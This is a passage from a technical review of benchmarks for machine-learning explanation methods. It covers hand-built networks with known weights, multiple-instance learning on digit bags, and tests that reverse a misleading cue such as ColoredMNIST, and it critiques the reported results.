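Brandt and colleagues noticed that the RISE maps seemed to be offset and couldn't find the cause, so we shouldn't take these results as a fair measure of RISE. But a deletion test should detect an offset map whatever the cause, and this one gave RISE the joint best score.

### Testing one kind of reasoning at a time

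Brandt and colleagues built their classifier from logical rules rather than a simple sum like counting colours. It has one neuron for each operation, and outputs are limited to between 0 and 1.

| Operation | Weights | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1, 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 1, 1 | 0 |
| NOT A | −1 | 1 |

These neurons combine small patterns of pixels into classes. One class requires that a certain pattern is missing from each of four positions. An explanation should then indicate the empty positions, but none of the fourteen methods fully did so. The weights include a constant that makes the NOT neuron output 1 when A is absent. Its input is then zero, so methods that trace active signals back through the network have nothing to follow. Kim and colleagues had to leave such cases out of their scores because their images had no pixels to mark. Here, the position where the missing pattern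 would have been can be read from the known weights.

Grad-CAM had a different problem. When the rule required a pattern at one position, Grad-CAM also highlighted copies elsewhere that later layers discarded. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) extended the approach to a hand-built vision transformer, an image network that relates patches to one another through attention. It reports the same two failures, along with incorrect explanations of non-linear relationships.

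*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) separates these kinds of reasoning further by using hand-built networks that each have one main behaviour, such as a weighted sum, an AND rule or a feature that cancels another. Lee, Wong and colleagues compare the benchmark to software unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program.

One of these tests exposed a bug in Captum, a popular software library. Some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should receive no attribution. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them a lot, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step in a different place from where DeepLIFT's inventors recommended. Moving the step to the recommended place reduced the error to zero. On trained networks the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so the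 bug would have been easy to miss without the hand-built network.

Knowing every weight in a model does not settle how to divide the credit among its inputs. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model that uses a patient's temperature unless the patient has recently taken a drug that lowers fever. Suppose the temperature would add 2 to the output, but the drug cancels it, so the output is 0. Their reference attribution removes the drug first, which raises the output to 2, so the drug gets −2 and the temperature gets +2. If we remove the temperature first, the output stays at 0 at both steps and both inputs get 0. Shapley values average the two orders, giving the temperature +1 and the drug −1.

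The Shapley values are therefore wrong by this reference, although they are a reasonable description of the same network. Their squared error is a quarter of the error of a map that gives both features zero. Lee and colleagues measured a similar ratio, with an error of 0.055 for sampled Shapley values and 0.175 for Integrated Gradients, which does give both features zero. Much of the Shapley method's error therefore comes from sharing credit differently from the reference.

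Rules such as OR require a similar choice about how to divide credit between inputs. When both inputs are true, Lee and colleagues divide the credit equally for both AND and OR. Brandt and colleagues divide it for OR but give each input full credit for AND. The same maps could therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

### Whether the results apply to trained networks

Nobody trains a network to detect the number 5 with two perfectly placed steps. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and defends the test by limiting what it is meant to prove. Let F be the class of networks on which a method is supposed to work, and let M(f) be the faithfulness of its explanations for a network f. The method is faithful at level γ if

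M(f) ≥ γ for every f in F

A single network that scores below γ refutes this claim, even if its weights are unusual. A network that scores γ or higher is only weak evidence for the claim, because the method may still fail on other networks in the class.

A method's failure on a hand-built network is a good answer to anyone who claims that the method works on all networks of a given type. One such network in *AttributionLab* has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters and uses only standard operations, so it is hard to exclude from such a claim. But most users need a method that works on trained networks, and a failure on a hand-built network doesn't establish how common the problem is among trained ones.

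Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, which provides some evidence on this. The table gives the error of each method against the reference attributions.

| Task and method | Hand-built | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling features, Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Cancelling features, sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Cancelling features, KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |
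| OR rule, Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| OR rule, gradient multiplied by input | 3.287 | 0.066 |

KernelSHAP did badly on cancelling features in both hand-built and trained networks, so the hand-built test correctly predicted its weakness. Integrated Gradients did better in trained networks than the hand-built test suggested. In the hand-built network, the cancelling feature switches off a neuron completely, so no gradient passes through it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons, some of which stay active. Multiplying the gradient by the input failed on the OR rule in the hand-built network, but this failure also almost disappeared after training.

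The trained networks, however, reproduce the intended function only approximately, which brings back the original uncertainty. Some of the error in the second column may come from explanations that correctly describe a network that learned a slightly different function.

### Checking concept rankings against measured effects

Setting the weights of a model with billions of parameters by hand is impractical, but researchers can train such a model on controlled images and measure what it uses to answer. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, for models that take images and text and answer in text. Their method ranks concepts, such as "red" or "square", by their influence on the answer.

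First, a separate image-and-text model scores how well each word fits each image. A linear regression then finds the direction in the large model's internal activations that best predicts these scores. A concept's importance is the average gradient of the answer along that direction, which indicates how the answer would change if the activations moved slightly towards the concept.

To test the method, Janizek and colleagues drew simple images with eight pairs of opposite features, including red and green, square and circle, and left and right. They fine-tuned a model called OpenFlamingo-4B to label the images "positive" or "negative", and varied the correlation between the features and the label from −1 to 1. They then measured each feature's effect on 200 new images in which every combination of the two features was equally common:

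effect = average P(positive) with the feature − average P(positive) without it

This measures the model's behaviour directly, so it doesn't matter whether the model learned the intended correlation. Across 800 comparisons, the correlation between the concept scores and the measured effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed on the two pairs that concerned position (left/right and top/bottom). Attribution maps are better suited to those features because they show where something is.

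The result for the six pairs is somewhat too favorable. For two of them, the words that Janizek and colleagues had planned to use did not get significant scores. After looking at the highest-ranked words, they replaced "empty" and "filled" with "loops" and "spots", and "striped" and "solid" with "bars" and "cube". The replacements describe the images sensibly, but a user who doesn't know the answer could not choose them this way.

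A simpler method, which only correlates the concept labels with the model's answers, agreed slightly better with the measured effects in this experiment. The two methods gave very different results when Janizek and colleagues made the correlations in the test data differ from those in the training data. One feature indicated "negative" during training but appeared mostly in positive test images. Their method gave it a negative score in 92 per cent of cases, and the correlational method did so in only 18 per cent.

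A negative score for the misleading feature was counted as correct because of how the training data was built. But the other feature predicted the training label perfectly, so a model could have reached full accuracy without using the misleading one. The misleading feature's true effect would then be zero, and a negative score would be wrong.

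## Experiments on bags of digits with a label for every member

Cutting a part out of a picture can leave a gap, and the gap may change the model's output. This is much less of a problem when the input is a set of separate images, because removing one still leaves an ordinary input. We can then look for the image that determined the output before looking for the pixels responsible.

*Multiple-instance learning* (MIL) trains models on sets called *bags*. Each bag has a single label, and MIL trains models without the labels of its members, called *instances*. MIL began in drug research (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). A molecule can take many shapes, and chemists may know that it binds to a target without knowing which shape binds.

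Under the *standard assumption*, a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance. If the instances have labels y₁ to y_K, each 0 or 1, the bag's label is

Y = max(y₁, …, y_K)

A negative bag therefore reveals the label of every member, while a positive bag reveals only that at least one member is positive.

### Max pooling and attention pooling

A typical MIL model turns each image k into a list of numbers hₖ, called an embedding. A pooling rule combines the embeddings into one list z, and a classifier turns z into the answer for the bag. In max pooling, each entry m of z is the largest value that any image has in that position:

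zₘ = maxₖ hₖₘ

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average instead, with weights that the network learns:

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ  aₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)  uₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

Here w and V are learned parameters, and the weights aₖ are positive and add up to 1 within each bag. Ilse and colleagues suggested reading the weights as an explanation, because the highest weights in a positive bag should ideally belong to the positive instances. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) write in *xMIL* that most studies that explain MIL models use these weights.

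For example, a bag might contain a 9, a 4 and a 1, with the rule that a bag is positive if it contains a 9. For simplicity, each embedding here is a single number that measures the evidence for a 9, and the classifier turns z into a probability with the logistic function.

| Image | Evidence h | Attention score u | Weight a | Contribution a × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.84 | 3.38 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
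| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.13 |

Max pooling gives z = 4 and a probability of 0.98. Attention pooling gives z ≈ 3.1 and a probability of 0.96, while a plain average gives z = 0 and a probability of 0.50.

The 9 correctly gets the largest weight, but the weights can't show that the 4 and the 1 lower the output, because a weight can't be negative. The weights are also hard to compare between bags. If we remove the 9, the probability falls to 0.18, as it should, but the weight of the 4 rises from 0.11 to 0.73. The image of the 4 and the evidence it provides are unchanged, but its weight rises because the weights have to add up to 1 even in a bag with no 9.

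With max pooling, if a bag contains two 9s with evidence scores of 4 and 3.9, only the first affects the answer, and removing either one hardly changes it. Both are positive instances by the rule, so the data ground truth marks both, although the model uses only one.

### How the bags are made

Ilse and colleagues also built MNIST-bags. For each bag, a program drew a size from a normal distribution, rounded it to a whole number and filled the bag with images of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it contained at least one 9, which is easy to mistake for a 4 or a 7. The average size was 10, 50 or 100 images, and the number of training bags ranged from 50 to 500. The 1,000 test bags contained only images absent from the training set.

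Zhang and colleagues made ten datasets, each with a different digit as the target. They made ten more from FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and ten from KuzushijiMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). About 5 per cent of the instances in the digit bags were positive, so a random ranking would have an AUC-PR of about 0.05.

Every image in these collections has its own label. The program uses these labels to label the bags, then withholds them from the model. If the model received them, the task would become ordinary digit recognition and would no longer test whether bag labels are enough to find the responsible image. Scoring uses the withheld labels as the data ground truth for every member.

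Accuracy on bags can't replace this score. In Ilse and colleagues' experiments, attention pooling, max pooling and a plain average of the embeddings all reached a bag AUC of 1.000 with an average of 100 images per bag and at least 300 training bags. A plain average gives every image the same weight, but a single 9 still shifts the average slightly, and the classifier can learn to detect that. A model can therefore label every bag correctly while its weights contain no information about which image was the 9. Ilse and colleagues published example bags in which attention picked out every 9, including one bag of 13 images, but in the digit experiments they scored only the bag predictions.

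Increasing bag size seems to make bags easier to label but the instances in them harder. With 500 training bags, the bag AUC of attention pooling rose from 0.986 to 1.000 as the average bag size grew from 10 to 100. One reason is that a negative bag of 100 images contains about 11 images of each of the other nine digits, all known to be negative. But Zhang and colleagues found that every method they tested became worse at labelling instances in the clothing bags as the bags grew. A larger positive bag has more instances that could be responsible for its label. Some of the drop may also come from the metric, AUC-PR, which tends to fall when positive instances make up a smaller share of the data.

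### The CausalMIL comparison of 2022

Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of labelling instances, including their own, CausalMIL, a generative model designed to separate the latent factors that determine an instance's label from those that only accompany it. The table gives the mean AUC-PR over the ten datasets of each kind, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters |
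|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net, max pooling | 0.702 ± 0.165 | 0.329 ± 0.450 | 0.616 ± 0.164 |
| Attention pooling | 0.776 ± 0.222 | 0.534 ± 0.144 | 0.654 ± 0.209 |
| KSA-MIL, attention that also relates instances to one another | 0.845 ± 0.122 | 0.617 ± 0.360 | 0.782 ± 0.116 |
| MIVAE, an earlier generative model | 0.921 ± 0.056 | 0.733 ± 0.271 | 0.838 ± 0.102 |
| CausalMIL | 0.981 ± 0.018 | 0.822 ± 0.168 | 0.934 ± 0.075 |

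All five methods did far better than chance on the digits, so bag labels contain enough information to find the responsible images. CausalMIL performed best on all three collections.

Results on clothing vary widely between targets. Max pooling's ten scores have a mean of 0.329 and a standard deviation of 0.450, which is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. It must therefore have found some kinds of garment almost perfectly and others almost never. Zhang and colleagues note that shirts are hard to tell from pullovers and coats. A classifier trained on instance labels would confuse some of these too, but the comparison doesn't include one, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from hiding the labels.

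Zhang and colleagues also report F-scores, which depend on a fixed threshold. They rescaled the attention weights to run from 0 to 1 and counted instances above 0.5 as positive. They chose one threshold for all methods because real applications usually have no instance labels to tune it on. This is sensible, but it can lower attention's F-score even when attention ranks the instances perfectly. Suppose a bag of seven images has two 9s with weights of 0.60 and 0.25, and the other five images have 0.03 each. After rescaling within the bag, the second 9 has a value of (0.25 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.39 and counts as negative. The AUC-PR is 1, but the F-score is only 0.67. In a negative bag, the same rescaling gives the highest weight a value of 1, which guarantees a false positive.

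On the digits, attention pooling had an F-score of 0.712 and CausalMIL had 0.966, a gap of 0.254. The gap in AUC-PR, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, is 0.205, so the choice of threshold can explain only a small part of CausalMIL's lead. AUC-PR may still put attention pooling at a disadvantage if it ranks instances from different bags together, because attention weights are comparable only within a bag.

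A more basic limit is that each method in the table trained its own model, so the scores show which system labels instances best but don't compare different explanations of the same model. If an attention model mistakes a 4 for a 9 and gives it a high weight, the weight is wrong about the data but may accurately describe what the model did.

### When members count against a label

CausalMIL works only under the standard assumption, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Under that assumption, an instance can make a bag positive, but no instance can count against a positive label. Hense and colleagues argue that this is too simple for most medical tasks. They replace instance labels with *evidence scores*, which are positive if an instance supports a label, negative if it counts against the label and zero if it is irrelevant. An instance's score may depend on the other instances in the bag.

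They tested explanations on three kinds of digit bag.

| Task | Label of the bag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four bags | 1 with an 8, 2 with a 9, 3 with both, 0 with neither | An 8 supports labels 1 and 3 and counts against 0 and 2. A 9 supports 2 and 3 and counts against 0 and 1. |
| Pos-neg | 1 if the bag has more different digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9, otherwise 0 | 4, 6 and 8 support label 1. 5, 7 and 9 count against it. |
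| Adjacent pairs | 1 if the bag contains two consecutive numbers from 0 to 4, otherwise 0 | A 4 supports label 1 if the bag also contains a 3, and is irrelevant otherwise. The same idea applies to 0, 1, 2 and 3. |

"Adjacent" refers to the numbers, so the 3 and the 4 can be anywhere in the bag. Konstantinov and Utkin (2021), in *Multi-Attention Multiple Instance Learning*, had earlier built bags in which position matters. In one of their tasks, a bag is positive if a 9 stands next to a 3. Ordinary attention pooling ignores order, so it can't represent this rule. It had an accuracy of 0.806 and an F1 score of 0.581, compared with 0.987 and 0.945 for a model that also uses each image's neighbours. The second model's scores imply that only about one bag in eight was positive, so labelling every bag negative would have been more accurate than ordinary attention. Checking whether the ordinary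 model's attention weights mark the right pair would make little sense, because that model never learned the rule.

To score an explanation on the evidence for and against a label, Hense and colleagues average two AUC-PR values. The first measures whether the supporting members have the highest scores, and the second whether the opposing members have the lowest:

score = ½ [AUC-PR(supporting, s) + AUC-PR(opposing, −s)]

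Attention weights score badly on this measure even when they are sensible, because attention gives each image a single weight for all four labels. For example, a bag might contain an 8, a 9, a 2 and a 5, with weights of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The bag's label is 3, and the two digits that determine it have the highest weights. For label 1, however, the 8 is evidence for the label and the 9 is evidence against it. Their weights are tied, so the AUC-PR for the supporting member is 0.5. Ranking the images from lowest to highest weight puts the 2 and the 5 ahead of the 9, so the AUC-PR for the opposing member is 0.25. The combined score is 0.375.

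In the four bags experiment, a digit can be evidence against other labels but never against its own bag's label. A bag labelled 1, for example, has an 8 and no 9, so nothing in it counts against label 1. The pos-neg experiment is a harder test in this respect because a positive bag can contain a 5, which counts against the positive label. In that experiment, the attention weights scored 0.45, barely above the 0.42 of random scores, although the model's bag AUC was 0.97.

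### Two attention maps instead of one

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, tried to fix this during training. CAR-MIL has two sets of attention weights over the same embeddings, with the same classifier. The first set makes the prediction, and the second has to change it while staying close to the first. The training objective is

L = L_cls + α·L_diff + λ·L_div

The first term rewards correct bag labels, and the second rewards a difference between the two predictions. The third penalises the distance between the two sets of attention scores, u and u′. In the digit experiments, this distance was the average of |uₖ − uₖ′| over the bag.

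In the bag with a 9, a 4 and a 1, the first scores were 3, 1 and 0. If the second scores are 1, 2 and 1, the weight of the 9 falls from 0.84 to 0.21 and the probability drops from 0.96 to 0.41. The images that gained weight, here the 4 and the 1, count against the answer, so the second set of weights can be used to locate the evidence against it.

Chraki and colleagues tested this on four bags and adjacent pairs. The table gives their scores on a scale from 0 to 100. "For" counts only supporting members, and "both" is the combined score.

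| Source of the instance scores | Four bags, for | Four bags, both | Adjacent pairs, for | Adjacent pairs, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary attention, weights | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Ordinary attention, one image at a time | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Additive model, image scores | 76.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| CAR-MIL, both sets of weights | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

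On four bags, the ordinary attention model almost always ranked the labels correctly, with a bag AUC of 99.1, but its weights scored only 53.1 on evidence for and against combined. Its weights and CAR-MIL's both scored 86.8 on supporting members, so the whole difference between their combined scores comes from opposing members. Because the combined score is an average, the ordinary weights must have scored about 19 on opposing members, which is worse than random. We should expect this when reversed weights rank the important digits last.

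The third row of the table matters most for judging the result. Chraki and colleagues fed each image to the same ordinary model as a bag of one and used the model's output as the score, instead of the attention weight. This raised the combined score from 53.1 to 87.7 without retraining. The model already distinguished evidence for a label from evidence against it, but the attention weights didn't show this. CAR-MIL's further gain of 2 points is about the size of the variation between runs.

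Hense and colleagues had also recovered this information from ordinary attention models, with a version of LRP that holds the attention weights fixed and traces the output back to each image. Their method scored 0.91 on the four-bags task, slightly above CAR-MIL's 0.897, though the two studies trained their models with different settings.

CAR-MIL has a clearer advantage on adjacent pairs. Feeding in one image at a time can't work fully there, because a 4 gets the same score whether or not the bag contains a 3. But the models also differed in how well they had learned the task, with a bag AUC of 85.7 for ordinary attention and 94.1 for CAR-MIL. Some of the ordinary model's apparent errors may accurately reflect a rule it learned badly.

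The additive model computes its output as a sum of one score per image, so these scores show exactly how much each image contributed to it. They still reached only 76.8 on four bags, with a standard deviation of 14.6 between runs. Either the model learned something other than the rule, or it divided the credit between images differently from the reference.

CAR-MIL's second map can also mislead anyone who reads it as a statement about the data. In every four-bags bag with label 1, label 3's score rose most under the second set of weights. But such a bag contains no 9, which label 3 requires, and shifting attention between its images can't add one. Under the labelling rule, ignoring the 8s would give label 0. Chraki and colleagues attribute the shift to the structure of the evidence, since an 8 supports both 1 and 3. The map shows how the model's scores move but doesn't identify what would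 change the true label.

### What a label for every member leaves open

Instance labels show which members are relevant under the rule, but not how much each member matters to a particular model, even one that follows the rule perfectly. Consider an adjacent-pairs bag with a 1, a 2, a 3, a 7 and a 9. The reference marks the 1, the 2 and the 3 as supporting a positive label. Removing the 1 leaves the pair 2 and 3, and removing the 3 leaves the pair 1 and 2. Only removing the 2 changes the answer. An explanation based on single removals would assign all the importance to the 2 and score the 1 and the 3 the same as the irrelevant digits. Its AUC-PR would be 0.73, even though it gives the correct effect of every removal.

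Removing an image from a bag leaves a valid bag, so bags are well suited to testing directly whether a model relies on that image. The digit scores for CausalMIL, xMIL and CAR-MIL instead use labels derived from the bag-labelling rule. They therefore measure agreement with the ground truth in the data, and support claims about the model only to the extent that the model learned the rule.

One score per member also can't show how the members work together, just as the Shapley values of two digits couldn't distinguish an AND rule from an OR rule. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of heat maps for MIL models in *Symb-xMIL*, and propose measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches decision rules that people can read.

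The labels don't show which features inside a member a model uses. A model might recognise a 9 by its closed loop, its straight stem or the thickness of the pen stroke, and all three would earn the same instance score if they picked out the same images. If every 9 were green and every other digit white, a model that relied only on colour would have an AUC-PR of 1, even though it had learned a shortcut. To detect this, we would need bags in which some 9s are white and some other digits are green.

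## Tests in which a misleading cue is reversed

Bags with some white 9s and some green digits other than 9 would weaken the link between colour and label. In many experiments, researchers go further and reverse the link. They train a model on data in which an easy cue goes with one label, then test it on data in which the cue goes with the opposite label. The rule that determines the label stays the same, so a model that follows the rule does equally well on both sets.

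The right digit matched the left one in nine out of ten of the two-digit images. The table shows the results when the right digit matches at random in the test images, or in only one out of ten.

| Model uses | Training accuracy | Test, cue random | Test, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| left digit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| right digit | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reversing the cue is more informative than making it random. If accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the model may have relied on the cue, or something else about the new images may have caused the fall. An accuracy of 10 per cent is much worse than guessing, and a model can be wrong that consistently only if it relies on something whose relationship to the label has been reversed.

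### A marker that switches sides

*Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) uses a reversed cue to check whether MIL models respect the standard assumption, under which nothing in a bag can count against a positive label. Raff and Holt call their datasets *algorithmic unit tests*. These check what a model learns from a specially designed dataset, whereas Lee and colleagues' tests check explanations.

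The instances are lists of 16 random numbers, which come in three kinds.

| Kind of instance | Its numbers | Role under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Background | mean 0, variance 1 | irrelevant |
| Positive | mean 0, variance 3, or mean 1, variance 1 | makes the bag positive |
| Marker | mean −10, variance 0.1 | irrelevant |

Every bag contains background instances. A positive bag also contains one to four positive instances, with the version of each chosen by coin flip. In training, the program adds a marker to every negative bag and no positive bag. At test time, it does the opposite.

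```
            Negative bag            Positive bag
Training    background, marker      background, positive instances
Test        background              background, positive instances, marker
```

Two simple rules separate the training bags perfectly: "positive if the bag contains a positive instance" and "positive if the bag contains no marker". The second is easier to learn because the marker's numbers are far from all the others. At test time, the first rule is still right about every bag, while the second is always wrong.

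The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 at test time.

Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. Four popular designs (MI-Net, the pooling layer behind Ilse and colleagues' attention model, a transformer and a graph network) had a training AUC of 1.000 and a test AUC of 0.000. Each of them ranked every negative test bag above every positive one. CausalMIL and mi-Net, a different model from MI-Net, both had a test AUC of 1.000. A seventh model, based on Hopfield networks, had an AUC of 0.495 even in training. Raff and Holt count it as a failure, but it doesn't meet their own criterion for failing because it never learned anything.

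mi-Net passes because it scores each instance separately and gives the bag the highest score, so adding a marker can never lower the bag's score. (Taking the maximum of the embeddings, entry by entry, does not guarantee this, since one entry could detect the marker and the classifier could give that entry a negative weight.) CausalMIL also bases its prediction for a bag on the most positive instance. The four models that failed combine the instances before classifying the bag, so the marker can count against a positive label.

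An AUC of 0.000 is easy to over-interpret, though. For example, a model might add 1 to a bag's score for a positive instance and subtract 10 for a marker.

| | Negative bag | Positive bag |
|---|---|---|
| Training | −10 | 1 |
| Test | 0 | −9 |
| Test without any markers | 0 | 1 |

This model has a training AUC of 1 and a test AUC of 0, like the four that failed. But it uses the positive instances, and it would rank every bag correctly if we removed the markers. The test AUC of 0 therefore shows that the marker outweighs the positive instances, not that the model ignores them. A third test set with no markers would distinguish models that use the positive instances from models that ignore them.

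The test bags also contain combinations that are absent from the training bags. No training bag contains both a positive instance and a marker, and none contains only background. The score therefore depends partly on how a model extrapolates to these new combinations.

### Whether a failing model is a bad model

Raff and Holt conclude that if a model fails the first test, nobody should use it where the standard assumption matters. Their examples include computer security, where one malicious program makes a computer infected no matter how many harmless programs it also holds. If harmless content can lower a detector's score, an attacker can evade the detector by adding harmless content. Raff and Holt cite attacks of this kind that worked on commercial antivirus software.

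This is a good argument for tasks that follow the standard assumption. But in Hense and colleagues' pos-neg bags, a 5 counts against a positive label. mi-Net could not learn that task because no added digit can lower its score, which is also why it passes the test here. A model that lets instances count against a label is faulty only if the task's labeling rule doesn't allow this.

Raff and Holt also call the accuracy gains of later MIL models suspect, since those models could have learned from the absence of some feature. Their experiment shows that these designs can learn the forbidden rule, but it provides little evidence of how common such rules are in models trained on tissue samples. The test's marker has a value of −10 among values near 0, which makes it about as easy to detect as a cue can be.

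### Two harder tests

The other two tests use a stricter rule, in which a bag is positive only if it contains two kinds of instance, A and B. A negative bag contains only one kind.

In the second test, the marker again appears in negative bags during training and in positive bags afterwards. The third test has no marker; the misleading cue is the number of instances. Negative training bags contain one or two instances of a single kind, while positive bags contain one or two of each. A model that labels a bag positive when it has at least three such instances would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. At test time, the negative bags contain 35 to 40 instances of one kind, so counting ranks every negative bag above every positive one.

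The table gives the AUC in training, followed by the AUC at test time.

| Model | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.000 | 0.744 → 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 → 1.000 | 0.745 → 0.500 | 0.752 → 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.807 → 0.827 | 0.992 → 1.000 |
| Attention's pooling layer | 1.000 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.477 |
| Transformer | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.949 → 0.000 | 0.998 → 1.000 |
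| Graph network | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.997 → 0.678 | 0.995 → 0.000 |

CausalMIL was not designed for this rule, and its training scores are about what we should expect. If a model scores each bag by its highest-scoring instance, the best it can do is give one kind of instance, say A, a high score. All the positive bags then score high, but so do the half of the negative bags that contain an A. This gives an AUC of 0.75.

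The pooling layer behind attention relied on the marker in the first test but not in the second. Whether a design uses a misleading cue therefore also depends on the data, and a result from one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Raff and Holt still judge a model with these two results unfit for the stricter rule, because the standard assumption is a special case of that rule.

Some of the figures for the second test are doubtful. MI-Net has a test AUC of 0.827 but a test accuracy of 0.000, and these can't both describe the same scores. A model that gets every bag wrong must score all the negative bags above its threshold and all the positive ones below it, which makes its AUC 0.

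mi-Net's fall to 0.000 is just as strange. A positive test bag contains at least as many instances of every kind as a negative one does, so the highest of its separate scores should tend to be at least as high. The AUC of such a model should be 0.5 or more, whatever scores it has learned. Raff and Holt blame overfitting, but overfitting can't have this effect on a true maximum. Either the network they tested let the instances influence one another's scores, or there is an error somewhere. The first test has neither problem, so its results deserve more weight.

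In the third test, mi-Net fails with an AUC of 0.496. If half of the 10,000 test bags are positive, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.006 in either direction, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing. CausalMIL's 0.500 in the second test is also no better than guessing, but it counts as a pass because only scores below 0.5 fail.

### Passing for no good reason

Raff and Holt also ran the tests on seven older methods based on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both. SIL, which ignores the standard assumption by design, passed the first test with an AUC of 0.998. MICA, which doesn't enforce the assumption either, had a perfect AUC but an accuracy of only 50 per cent. MissSVM, which enforces it, barely passed with an AUC of 0.551.

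Raff and Holt therefore write that their tests "are not certificates of correctness". As with the hand-built networks, a failure is evidence that a method can break the assumption, but a method that passes may still break it in other cases.

### ColoredMNIST

In the marker test, a perfect model could ignore the cue and lose nothing. ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, is harder because the misleading cue predicts the training labels *better* than the true cause does. A program makes each image in three steps:

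1. It gives digits from 0 to 4 the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. It flips the label with a probability of 25 per cent.
3. It colours the digit red or green, depending on the flipped label. The colour matches the label in 80 per cent of the images in one training set and 90 per cent in another, but in only 10 per cent of the test images.

A model that recognises every digit and ignores colour will be right 75 per cent of the time on both training and test images, as *Fishr* (2021) notes for the test set. It can't do better from shape alone, because the labels are flipped at random and the shape of a digit doesn't help predict which ones. The two training sets in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) have 30,000 images each, so a model that uses only colour will be right 85 per cent of the time on average across them, but only 10 per cent of the time on the test images.

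Colour does better than shape in training because the program chooses it *after* flipping the label, which means that the colour contains information about the flip. A model might be expected to combine the two, but this doesn't help. When shape and colour point to different labels, the odds are

colour right : shape right = (0.85 × 0.25) : (0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 1.9 : 1

so the best policy in training is to follow the colour every time. A model that does this has not made a mistake by the standards of its training data. It has found the most accurate rule available.

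The only sign that colour is misleading is that its reliability differs between the two training sets. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method meant to use this difference by searching for features for which the same classifier is best in every training set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the example of telling cows from camels, where such features might leave out the background colour.

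*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares several training methods on these images and on ColoredFashionMNIST, which replaces the digits with pictures of clothes and footwear. The paper's method, iCaRL, is designed to recover the latent factors behind an image and predict the label only from the factors that cause it. The table gives training and then test accuracy, in per cent.

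| Method | ColoredMNIST | ColoredFashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 → 10.5 | 83.2 → 22.5 |
| IRM | 59.3 → 62.8 | 75.0 → 55.3 |
| iCaRL | 70.6 → 68.8 | 75.0 → 73.6 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 71.8 → 71.4 | 74.8 → 74.7 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 → 75 | 75 → 75 |

Ordinary training on the digits gives almost exactly the 85 and 10 per cent we calculated for colour alone. This is strong evidence about the model ground truth, obtained without an attribution map.

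We need the level of accuracy as well as the fall, because a model that guesses also shows no fall. IRM's accuracy on the digits didn't fall at all, but at 62.8 per cent it was well short of the 71.4 per cent for greyscale images, and it varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. The model had mostly stopped following colour without learning shape very well.

### A score above the limit

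Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment with CausalMIL. They grouped the training images into bags and gave the model only the bags' labels, then tested it on single images with the reversed colours. They compared its accuracy with results that came mostly from Lu and colleagues.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CausalMIL, ColoredMNIST | 0.919 | 0.892 |
| CausalMIL, ColoredFashionMNIST | 0.873 | 0.816 |

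Zhang and colleagues conclude that CausalMIL is much better than the supervised methods, which received a label for every image. But the scores are too high if they measure agreement with the flipped labels. In that case, no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85 per cent in training. Memorising individual images could explain a higher training score, but not a higher score on new images. At test time, a model could exceed 75 per cent only by linking each colour to the opposite of its usual label in training, and such a model would do very badly in training, so no single rule exceeds 75 per cent on both sets.

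Zhang and colleagues say they built the training bags from the flipped labels, but they don't specify in the paper or its appendix which labels they used for scoring. The instructions for their code name the notebook for this experiment but don't settle which labels were used either. The published description therefore doesn't determine what 0.892 means. The obvious explanation is that the scores measure agreement with the labels from before the flips, where a model that recognises shapes could reach 100 per cent.

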